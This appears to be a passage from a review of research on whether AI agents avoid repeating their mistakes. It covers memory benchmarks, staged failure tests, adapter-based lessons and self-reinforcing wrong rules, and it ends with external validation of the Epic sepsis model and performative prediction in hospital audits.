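The mechanism score measures how far the agent's records show it saving, retrieving and applying the relevant information. This is useful supporting evidence, but an agent can open a note and still reach the right answer for another reason, just as a model can write reasoning that its answer does not depend on. As a stronger test for future work, Xue and colleagues suggest deleting or corrupting the note to see whether the behaviour changes.

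The column on stored evidence doesn't strictly measure learning from experience, because the experimenters planted that evidence before the first episode. The tasks are also synthetic. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generated them and the grading rules, and three of the researchers checked them. GPT-5.4 had the largest gain, which might raise the suspicion that generating the tasks gave it an advantage, but Opus 4.6 gained 0.19, close to the middle of the group.

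A learning gain can also grow because the control gets worse, so choosing between versions by gain alone can favour the one that performs worse. Xue and colleagues added a rule to Hermes that blocks an answer until the agent has consulted its memory. The overall gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17, but the score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. The score without memory must have fallen further, from 0.53 to 0.38, perhaps because the rule interferes when there is no memory to consult.

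Hermes+, the full set of changes that Xue and colleagues propose, raised the average gain from 0.13 to 0.15. Over three runs, the gains varied by about 0.04 for Hermes and 0.06 for Hermes+, so the researchers do not claim a stable overall improvement.

### Plain context against memory systems

*Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench; Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six longer tasks built around facts that a model could not know in advance. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with cryptic column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Each correct answer earns 1 − (exploratory queries used / 15), and a wrong answer earns nothing. Halfway through, a migration changes some of the tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

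In the control, the same system answers each question with no history. Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement and call the result normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues used the same division for simulatability.

On the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.1 of 40 points with its history and 8.2 without it. Its normalised gain was about 44%, or 13.9 of the 31.8 points it could still have gained.

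Across the six tasks, the best result came from the simplest method, which leaves the whole history in the model's context. The alternatives in this table are a notepad that the model edits itself, Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons:

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – |
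| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – |

Asawa and colleagues' results suggest that dedicated memory systems gave no reliable advantage over plain context. They conclude that plain context outperforms these systems, but that is too broad for their results on learning gain, where Mem0 tied with full history and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad. ACE was the most expensive system, at about $63 per full run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

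*SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models and found that an added memory system did not reliably beat the memory already built into the software. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) lets experimenters compare how agents that act in an environment perform on an advanced task with no practice, with the full record of two easier related tasks, or with only a summary of the skills they learned from those tasks.

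In CL-Bench, history made agents worse in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task, all in bug fixing, poker or a medical forecasting task. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the poker game's betting unit) over 120 hands when it played each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

Smaller differences in poker are less certain. Asawa and colleagues ran the version without history only once for each system and task, and their margins of error don't account for luck in that run. Without history, the five systems built on GPT-5.4 won between 65 and 142 big blinds. Some of this spread comes from other differences between the systems, but it is wider than any gain or loss that Asawa and colleagues attribute to GPT-5.4's memory.

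The medical task also shows why the score matters as well as the gain. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems but still had the lowest score, because it had done so badly without history.

An agent may also draw the wrong lesson from a mistake. In a sales task, one agent concluded that its forecast for bed frame sales in New York had been too high, so it predicted about 228 a year for the next five years. After the following round, it concluded that this was too low and made a new forecast that started at 321 and rose to 580. Each time, the agent reacted to the latest result and discarded its earlier beliefs about long-term demand.

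### Knowledge, evidence and progress in AstronautBench

An agent can learn about a task without getting better at it. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, November 2026) measured learning and improvement separately in the video game Outer Wilds. The player explores a small solar system for about 22 minutes, until the sun explodes and the game resets. Only the player's knowledge carries over, and much of the game is inaccessible without it.

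After each of eight loops, Yu and Tian counted the places the agent had reached and the "rumour facts" (clues in the game's log) it had uncovered. They also asked it 164 questions about the game's world. For each answer, the agent had to cite the supporting moment in its recorded play, and two language models judged whether the recording supported the answer.

The measures moved apart for an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol:

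| Measure | Early result | After loop 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 14.6% (loop 1) | 26.8% |
| Correct and supported by the cited evidence | 11.0% to 11.6% (loop 1) | 15.9% to 18.3% |
| Rumour facts uncovered | 9 (loop 3) | 9 |
| Places reached | 44 (loop 3) | 57 |
| Records in memory | 618 (loop 3) | 1,046 |

Judged by rumour facts alone, the agent seemed to stop improving after the third loop, though its answers suggest that it kept learning. But at the end, the cited evidence supported only 26 to 30 of its 44 correct answers. It may have guessed some of the others or known them from training.

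After loop 3, the agent gave 21 newly correct answers. Twelve of them cited only evidence from earlier loops, so the agent may have been making better use of old observations. It answered none of the ten or so questions about how to do something, such as getting past an electrical barrier.

Yu and Tian also combine knowledge and evidence into a single score, which adds a point for a supported correct answer and subtracts one for an unsupported correct answer. Over the eight loops, this score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 with one judge and rose from 8.5 to 9.8 with the other, so whether the agent improved depends on the judge.

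AstronautBench has weaker controls than the other tests. The questions begin after the first loop, so there is no score from before the agent had played, and Yu and Tian acknowledge that both models they tested may have learned about the game in training. They also ran GPT-6.1 Sol without its knowledge base, and it reached 47 places instead of 57. But they told only the agent with the knowledge base that it would face questions, and they ran each version once, so the difference could come from the knowledge base, the advance notice of questions or chance.

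### Higher scores with the same mistake

None of these benchmarks reports how often an agent repeats a particular harmful mistake. Even a well-controlled learning gain is an average over everything that earns points, so an agent can improve in one area and keep making the same mistake in another.

The database task makes this easy to see. Suppose an agent answers 20 questions, four of them about the prices of electronics, and gets those four wrong because it reads cents as dollars. It answers the other 16 correctly after nine exploratory queries each. On the next 20 questions, again with four about electronics, it makes the same four errors but needs only three queries for each of the others:

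| | First 20 questions | Next 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each correct answer | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average score | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Price questions answered wrongly | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The agent's score doubles, but its repeat rate is 100%. Comparison with a control without history would confirm that the agent had learned something, but a shop using its answers would still misprice every item.

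In AstronautBench, an invisible substance called ghost matter injures or kills a player who walks into it. One of the benchmark's 164 questions is what ghost matter does. The benchmark doesn't measure deaths, so an agent could earn credit for answering correctly even if it walked into ghost matter in every loop.

PAST-Bench recorded a case in which an agent saved a lesson but did not use it later. In an early session, the agent learned that outside observers could appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the original notes. Later, a user asked it to share a note with the people who should receive it. The agent sent the note to all four participants, including the outside observer, without checking the saved rule. This happened in Hermes, which improved MiniMax-M2.7's average in all four categories.

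PAST-Bench's tests of replacing old information come closest to measuring whether an agent repeats its mistakes. They check whether the agent goes back to an old fact or rule after a user has corrected it. GLM-5.1's score on these tests rose from 0.53 to 0.90 with memory. But someone else usually supplies the correction, so the agent does not have to notice its own failure or work out what caused it.

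EBR-bench's fatigue figures also track one kind of mistake over time, but they cannot give a repeat rate, because some fatigue is unavoidable and the number of rounds does not equal the number of avoidable hazards. Staged tests, such as those used for BenchTrace's failure avoidance rate, are better suited to measuring repeated mistakes.

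## Experiments that stage the same mistake again

Measuring a repeat rate requires situations in which a known mistake could happen again, and the benchmarks in the last section produce those situations only by chance. BenchTrace, which Huang and colleagues released in May 2026, creates them by cutting off recorded episodes just before a known failure.

### How BenchTrace works

Huang and colleagues recorded language-model agents on six kinds of task: text adventure games from the Jericho collection, household chores, grid navigation, science experiments, web shopping and travel planning. They kept 1,821 episodes, each with at least one failure. Two language models labelled the failures, and a human expert settled disagreements about the most serious ones.

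One failure mode in Jericho is "feedback blindness", in which the agent repeats an action after the game has told it that the action doesn't work. A test for this mode goes as follows:

1. The agent goes through a recorded episode that contains feedback blindness, and its memory system stores whatever lesson it extracts.
2. The agent may go through other recorded episodes, none of which contains feedback blindness.
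3. The experimenters take a recorded episode with feedback blindness and cut it off just before the failure.
4. The agent continues from that point, and a program checks whether the recorded failure happens again.

The failure avoidance rate is then

FAR = test cases in which the agent avoids the recorded failure / all test cases

Every test case is an exposure, so 1 − FAR is close to a repeat rate. However, the recorded failures come from many agents, so the tested agent may have seen a mistake it never made.

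The distance between lesson and test is the number of recorded episodes the agent goes through before the test, including the one with the lesson. At distance 1 the test immediately follows the lesson, and at distance 10 nine other episodes come between them.

The similarity between the lesson and the test can also vary. In the easiest version, both use the same recorded episode. In a harder version, they use different episodes of the same subtask, such as two attempts at one adventure game. In the hardest, the lesson comes from a different subtask, such as another game in the Jericho collection.

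The program checks whether the agent repeated a one-step failure by looking for any later step that produces the same response from the environment as the recorded failure did. For longer failures, such as walking in circles, it checks whether any stretch of the new run reproduces at least half of the recorded observations. Huang and colleagues had a person and a language model judge 180 sampled cases, and tested the program on the 132 where the two agreed. The program matched their shared verdict in 81.8% of those cases, with 88.6% for one-step failures and 74.2% for longer ones. Its true accuracy is probably lower, because the test left out the 48 cases on which the person and the language model disagreed.

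The program also gives credit to an agent that avoids the recorded failure by doing something else useless.

### Scores and avoidance

Most of the memory methods that Huang and colleagues tested build on an idea popularised by Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, a Reflexion agent writes a short critique of what went wrong, and the critique goes into its context for the next attempt. The model's weights stay the same, so everything the agent learns is in the text.

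The table gives the results on Jericho. The score is the average percentage of progress through the game:

| Method | Score, Qwen3-32B | FAR, Qwen3-32B | Score, GPT-4.1 | FAR, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory) | 23.5 | 30.1% | 25.5 | 31.3% |
| RAG (retrieves similar episodes) | 25.0 | 29.0% | 27.9 | 22.2% |
| ReMem (reasons over and condenses memories) | 23.8 | 43.1% | 28.2 | 30.7% |
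| MemRL (learns which memories to retrieve) | 24.5 | 31.8% | 31.0 | 29.6% |
| Reflexion (writes self-critiques) | 23.0 | 31.9% | 27.7 | 30.0% |
| EvoTest (retrieves memories, rewrites the prompt) | 23.2 | 38.1% | 26.4 | 31.7% |
| AutoSkill (collects reusable skills) | 23.6 | 30.8% | 25.8 | 32.2% |

With Qwen3-32B, the agents' scores differ by at most two points, while ReMem's FAR is 13 points above that of the agent with no memory. ReMem would seem to have learned almost nothing if it were judged by score alone. Progress in these games requires a long series of correct moves, so an agent can avoid one mistake and still get no further.

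The agent with no memory avoided 30% of the failures, so a FAR has to be compared with that baseline. Across all six tasks, Qwen3-32B's FAR was above the baseline in 29 of 36 combinations of method and task. With GPT-4.1, which Huang and colleagues tested on only two tasks, it was above the baseline in 4 of 12, and ReMem's advantage on Jericho disappeared. These results suggest that a memory method that works with one model may not work with another, though both models date from 2025 and the results may not apply to current ones.

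Reflexion's own effect on FAR was small. With Qwen3-32B, it ranged from a loss of 4.1 points on web shopping to a gain of 6.7 on science experiments. On Jericho, however, the recorded failure occurred an average of 1.89 times after the cut-off with Reflexion, down from 3.31. The agent was still about as likely to make the mistake, but apparently stopped repeating it sooner.

An agent can also complete more tasks while doing worse at avoiding recorded failures. In grid navigation, ReMem won 33.5% of games, compared with 4.9% for the agent with no memory, but its FAR was the lowest of any method at 14.6%. This may be because an agent heading the right way can pass through some of the same squares as the recorded failure, which the program counts as a repeat.

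### Diagnosing the failure

BenchTrace separately tests whether a model can diagnose recorded failures. For each episode, the model must judge whether there is room for improvement, identify the steps that went wrong, and explain the cause. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each got all three right for fewer than 30% of episodes.

Most of the difficulty was in locating and diagnosing the failure. Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but every episode contains a failure, so a model that always answered yes would always be right.

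The location test is strict. The score is the number of steps that appear in both the model's answer and the annotated range, divided by the number that appear in either, and it must be at least 0.6. If the failure covers steps 10 to 19 and the model picks 12 to 21, they share 8 of 12 steps, so the answer passes with 0.67. If the failure is a single step and the model picks that step and the next, the answer scores 0.5 and fails. The two language models that labelled the data also often disagreed about location. Even with a looser threshold of 0.5, their agreement ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Some of the models' failures on this test may therefore reflect real uncertainty about where a mistake begins.

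Huang and colleagues then checked whether a model that understood a failure was more likely to avoid it later. For single-step failures, FAR was 48.5% when the model had correctly detected, located and diagnosed the original failure, and 37.3% otherwise. Going by the published figures, FAR was only about 21% when the model had found the right step but misdiagnosed the cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong diagnosis may mislead the agent in these cases.

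That is plausible, but nobody assigned the diagnoses at random. Some mistakes may be both easy to diagnose and easy to avoid. A better test would give half the agents a correct diagnosis written by a person and the other half a wrong one, then compare their FARs on the same cases.

Even after a correct diagnosis, the agents repeated about half of the mistakes.

### Delay

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as other episodes accumulate. These are the FARs for Qwen3-32B on Jericho when the lesson and the test came from the same recorded episode:

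| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory) | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

EvoTest's FAR falls by nearly two-thirds, but forgetting probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The agent with no memory had no lesson to forget, and its FAR also falls, from 23.3% to 8.3%, so the test cases at distance 10 were probably harder. EvoTest's advantage over that agent shrinks from 25 points to 8, while ReMem's grows from 14 to 28.

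The numbers at distance 10 are also very uncertain. Percentages such as 8.3% and 36.4% match one success in 12 and four in 11, so each figure may rest on about a dozen cases. The evidence is consistent with irrelevant memories crowding out a useful one, but it doesn't establish how fast lessons fade. Measuring that would require the same test cases at every distance.

Here, the lesson may still be in the agent's memory, but the agent doesn't retrieve it. Intrinsic fear was designed to prevent forgetting with a different cause, the loss of old catastrophes from the training data.

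### Lessons applied too rigidly

A lesson can also hurt performance on a task it does not fit. When the lesson came from a different Jericho game and the test followed immediately, all six memory methods scored below the agent with no memory. AutoSkill avoided the largest share of recorded failures (a FAR of 46.2%, against 26.7% with no memory) but made the least progress, scoring 17.6 against 23.9.

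Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in scores to lessons that are too specific. In a detective game, one agent wrote that it should always go north from the chief's office and that the restaurant was a deadly trap. Those lessons are useless in a game with a different map. Another agent wrote after the same game that it should examine any object a character hands over and avoid areas that had previously led to death, which could help in other games. The drop mostly disappeared at longer distances, perhaps because the agents had by then seen more varied episodes.

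The opposite fault is to overgeneralize, applying a sound rule where it does not belong. Suppose a user tells a financial assistant to use a particular revenue measure for enterprise clients, and the assistant then uses it for every client. If a test covered only enterprise clients, the assistant would appear to have learned successfully.

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tests for this directly with 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each, a user corrects the agent's work on one company, and the agent then handles a request about another. Some scenarios check whether the agent applies the correction to the new company, and others check whether it respects exceptions and limits. A language model scores each answer against a list of requirements, and a program can change the score to zero, for instance if the agent calls a forbidden tool.

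The researchers' memory system met 95% of the requirements on average, compared with 55% for a simple system that retrieves chunks of old conversations. It turns each correction into an explicit instruction that states when it applies, and gives it to the agent at a matching point in its work. In an earlier version, agents often ignored corrections stored in the user's own words but reliably followed instructions that the system had written based on the agents' mistakes with tools.

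The 95% figure needs independent confirmation, because Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed both the benchmark and the system. Each scenario also starts with an empty memory, so the test doesn't show how the system performs when hundreds of unrelated lessons compete with the relevant one. And a person supplies the correction, so the agent doesn't have to diagnose the mistake, which the models in BenchTrace struggled to do.

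Another way to limit over-general lessons is to have the model state when each lesson it extracts applies and when it does not, as the memory system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) does.

### Lessons stored as small weight changes

Written lessons work only if the agent retrieves them and acts on them. Self-Direction, a method Kansal and colleagues published in October 2026, stores lessons in adapters instead. After a failed task, the model reviews its own run, writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour and trains an adapter on them. The whole process takes about eight minutes on one processor. When a similar task fails later, the system loads the adapter from the task with the most similar description.

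Kansal and colleagues tested whether these repairs last. They took 185 tasks on which the agent had already failed and had it attempt each one on three further occasions, with up to two full tries each time. A matched agent got the same number of tries but no adapters. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| | Retrying without adapters | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier failures | 185 | 185 |
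| Solved on the first later occasion | 42 | 52 |
| Solved on the first two | 22 | 40 |
| Solved on all three | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

Self-Direction nearly doubled the number of tasks solved every time, but 150 of the 185 tasks still failed at least once. Of those, 133 failed on the first later occasion, so the main problem was finding a repair at all.

The improvement was also uneven. The number of tasks solved on all three occasions rose from 7 to 20 out of 101 for the general-assistant tasks in GAIA, but only from 6 to 7 out of 44 for command-line tasks.

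The control agent, which had no adapters, solved 18 of its earlier failures every time. It had probably been unlucky on some of those tasks the first time. Without this control, a study would have credited Self-Direction's lessons with all 35 of its successes, including some that retrying alone could produce.

This test counts any repeated failure on a task, even if the agent fails because of a different mistake. For example, an agent might misread a spreadsheet the first time and run out of steps the second. The repeat rate for the original mistake could therefore be lower than the rate in the table. It could also be higher, since an agent can repeat the original mistake and then succeed on its next try.

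Matching the lesson to the failure made a large difference. On GAIA, the full method recovered 27.7% of initial failures. When Kansal and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the failures, it recovered at most 16.7%. When they loaded the least relevant adapter, recovery fell to 9.6%, lower than the rate from trying again.

Some lessons did transfer to harder tasks. Adapters trained on easy GAIA tasks raised the success rate on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%. A second try without an adapter would have reached 43%, so the lessons account for roughly eight of the 10.5 percentage points gained.

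Self-Direction loads an adapter only after the original model has failed, so an over-general lesson can't spoil a task the model would have solved anyway. But someone or something has to notice each failure, and the repair comes too late for a mistake that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

### How a wrong lesson can reproduce itself

All of these methods depend on the lesson being right. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", in which a wrong lesson could survive even after someone deletes it.

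Suppose a household agent stores the rule "always search the cabinets first", although the objects it needs are usually in plain sight. On later tasks it follows the rule, wastes time, and still sometimes succeeds. When it reviews its successful runs for lessons, they all begin with a cabinet search, so it infers the same rule again. Deleting the original rule does not help much, because the records of those runs remain.

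Wang and colleagues divide the cycle into three probabilities. When the agent writes a new rule, q is the chance that it draws on runs in which it had a suspect rule in its context, α is the chance that the new rule is then suspect too, and η is the chance that the agent stores it. The chance of all three is

q × α × η

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the formula gives 0.16 each time the agent writes a rule. Leaving suspect runs out of the review lowers q, and checking new rules before storing them lowers η. The formula doesn't show that errors will multiply, since each value can change as the memory changes.

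The direct evidence for the cycle is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. They then traced each rule's ancestors, the earlier rules that were in the agent's context during the runs from which it wrote the new one. In most of the six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

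Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. If the agent retrieves certain rules mainly on hard tasks, those rules will look harmful even if they are sound. New rules written from those tasks will probably be retrieved on hard tasks too, so they will look harmful as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty. They also don't report how many rules were in each group, so the 55-point gap could be based on very few rules.

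Two of their experiments come closer to showing causes. In one, they gave an agent useful rules, wrong rules or no rules on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It succeeded on 40% of tasks with useful rules, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. The useful rules seem to have helped, but the gap between wrong rules and none is about one task. The experiment ended there, so it could not show whether the wrong rules would reappear.

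In the other, the agent wrote guidance for each task and then either stored it for later tasks or discarded it:

| Model and task | Success when discarding guidance | Success when storing it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, web shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, web shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

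This is good evidence that storing guidance lowered success in these settings, particularly for the weaker model. It is less convincing evidence of error reproduction, because stored guidance could also lower success by taking up context or by being applied directly to tasks it does not fit.

The missing experiment is fairly simple. An experimenter would plant a wrong rule in the memory of some agents but not others, let them all work for a while, and then delete the rule but keep the records of the runs. If the rule then appeared more often among the agents that had originally been given it, that would show that the error had persisted through the records.

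### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Anti-Persistence, that discards guidance after every task. The agent keeps only records of what it did and whether it succeeded. For each new task, it either uses the records of similar past runs unchanged or writes temporary guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, set out an overall strategy, or warn against past failures.

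To choose among these four options, the agent looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and calculates

score of an option = average past reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of tasks it looked up, n is the number on which it used that option, and c is 0.5. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks, and the reward is slightly lower if the option required an extra call to the model. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried. In a worked example about heating an egg, warnings had been used on two of ten similar tasks with an average reward of 0.65. Their score is 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four.

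Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks across nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 53.5% for an agent that kept only its past runs, 52.9% for Reflexion, and 49.0% for an agent that kept only rules. Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations.

Wang and colleagues measured only success, so these figures do not show that old mistakes became rarer. The method also does not fully prevent mistakes from recurring. Temporary guidance still affects what the agent does, the record of the run stays in memory, and the agent may draw the same wrong conclusion from that record next time.

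Discarding every rule also discards good ones. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, check each rule before storage, the agent that kept only rules improved its success on web shopping from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the checked rules to the Anti-Persistence agent as well, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a rule that passes the check may still be unhelpful in the task at hand.

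### A protocol for testing repeated mistakes

A more complete test would combine the staged exposures of BenchTrace, the matched retries of Self-Direction and the scope checks of Vahdat and Vaezipoor. Take a simulated household agent that has shrunk a wool jumper in a hot wash. One copy of the agent keeps its lesson and another has no memory of the event. Both copies then go through five tests:

1. **Same case.** The experimenter restores the situation just before the agent started the hot wash.
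2. **Similar case.** The agent has to wash a wool scarf in a different home with a different machine.
3. **Delay.** The agent does nine unrelated chores and then faces the same two cases again.
4. **Unrelated tasks.** The agent cooks and tidies, to show whether the lesson gets in the way.
5. **Needless avoidance.** The agent has to wash cotton towels that need a hot wash.

In the first three tests, the agent should pass only if the clothes end up clean and undamaged. Otherwise, an agent that never does the laundry would pass.

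These invented results show why all five are necessary:

| Test | No lesson | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washes the same jumper safely | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Washes a wool scarf safely | 30% | 35% | 90% |
| Washes the scarf safely after nine other chores | 30% | 30% | 85% |
| Completes unrelated chores | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Gives cotton towels a hot wash | 95% | 95% | 20% |

Agent A has learned about one jumper. Agent B has learned to avoid hot washes, so it protects wool but leaves the towels dirty. The first test alone doesn't distinguish the agents, and B would look almost ideal if judged only on the first three.

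The experimenter should also report how many times the agent made the mistake in each run, since an agent that shrinks one garment and stops has done better than one that shrinks five. Each test needs far more than a dozen runs. An experimenter needs about 93 runs with the lesson and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in safe washes from 30% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

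## Hospital audits: prediction models that change the outcomes they learn from

Hospital auditors have to use the records of real patients, which the model may already have influenced. They cannot rerun a case from the hour before a missed sepsis alert, as an experimenter can with a simulated household agent.

### Testing a model on other hospitals' patients

External validation means testing a model on data from patients and hospitals that its developers did not use to build it. A model can do well on its developers' data by relying on local habits, such as how soon one hospital orders blood tests, and then do badly elsewhere.

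The best-known case concerns the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. These counts follow from the published figures for the hospital's alert threshold:

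| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had also recognised most of the 843 cases it detected. Only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have speeded up. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as saying that the model found 7% of the sepsis patients "who were missed by a clinician". The 183 patients are 7% of everyone with sepsis, not of those whom clinicians missed.

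Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

An audit at one hospital cannot show how a model performs everywhere. Tuttle and colleagues cite validations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in patients who are already very ill, so the model may perform worst in the hospitals that need it most.

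### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran unseen in the background. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version did better at every site.

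The researchers set each site's threshold so that the new version would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another site's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Between 13% and 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the old version.

The study behind the 60% figure excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, because scores are unreliable then if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as missed, the share caught there falls from 60% to 42%.

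In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. It scored patients during 198,494 visits from March to August 2024, but clinicians never saw the scores. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

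Those averages make the model look somewhat better than it is. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among admitted emergency patients, AUROC under the sepsis definition used to train the model was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes how well the model distinguishes seriously ill patients from people well enough to go home.

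Like the imagined sepsis tool in earlier sections, the first Epic model seems to have relied on signs that staff already suspected sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that its accuracy was no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The new version did better. At the four health systems, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they used only scores from before the lactate order.

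### Drift and missing outcomes

A model can get worse after it passes validation. This is called drift, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists causes such as new laboratory equipment, different patients and changes in how staff code diagnoses. It also says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

The usual way to monitor drift is to recalculate a model's accuracy at regular intervals. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan with quarterly reviews, under which the developer must revalidate the model if AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* suggests checking each prediction as new patients arrive, so that a continually updated model is always tested on patients it has not yet been trained on.

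Dutta and colleagues calculated AUROC every week and found no drift, though their study lasted less than six months. They had about 243 sepsis cases a week. The group's two smallest hospitals together had about four a week, and a weekly AUROC based on four cases would vary widely even if the model never changed.

Outcomes also take time to observe. If a laboratory replaces its equipment in January, a check based on six-month survival cannot include the first affected patients until July.

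Hospital records miss some outcomes. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model gives a low score to a patient whose sepsis nobody recognises, the audit counts that score as correct. An alert may also cause the opposite error by prompting a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The audit then counts the alert as correct.

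The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the new version's accuracy. It could also have biased the comparison with the old version, because nobody saw the old version's scores, so they could not prompt any orders. Recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites, so the effect was probably small.

### When successful treatment looks like a wrong prediction

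A more serious problem arises when an alert leads to effective treatment. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients of a certain type each year. Without a particular treatment, 400 die. A model trained on those records correctly predicts a 40% risk of death, and the hospital adopts a rule to treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. Doctors treat all 1,000 patients, and 200 die.

An auditor who compares the prediction with the outcome will conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two. The developer then retrains it on the latest year's records, and it predicts 20%. That is below the threshold, so treatment stops:

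| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 400 |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2, after an update | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3, after another update | 40% | Yes | 200 |

Each update fits the previous year's data perfectly, yet deaths average 300 a year, compared with 200 if the developer had left the model alone. The risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and the rule for deciding whom to treat requires the risk without treatment.

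Results in real hospitals would probably not swing this sharply, because doctors do not rely on a single score and developers may mix old records with new ones. The bias would still be in the same direction, and better treatment would increase it.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a repeating cycle in which a developer fits a model, and using the model changes the data. The paper's everyday example is a route planner that recommends the fastest road to so many drivers that the road becomes congested.

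Perdomo and colleagues also defined performative stability, which means that predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. Whether a stable prediction exists in the hospital example depends on the treatment threshold:

| Treat if predicted risk is above | Stable prediction | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 200 |
| 30% | None | 200 and 400 in turn |
| 50% | 40% | 400 |

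With a treatment threshold of 50%, the model predicts a 40% risk of death, so nobody gets the treatment and 40% die. Stability is a poor goal by itself, because this model is stable and perfectly calibrated while 200 people die each year whom the treatment would have saved.

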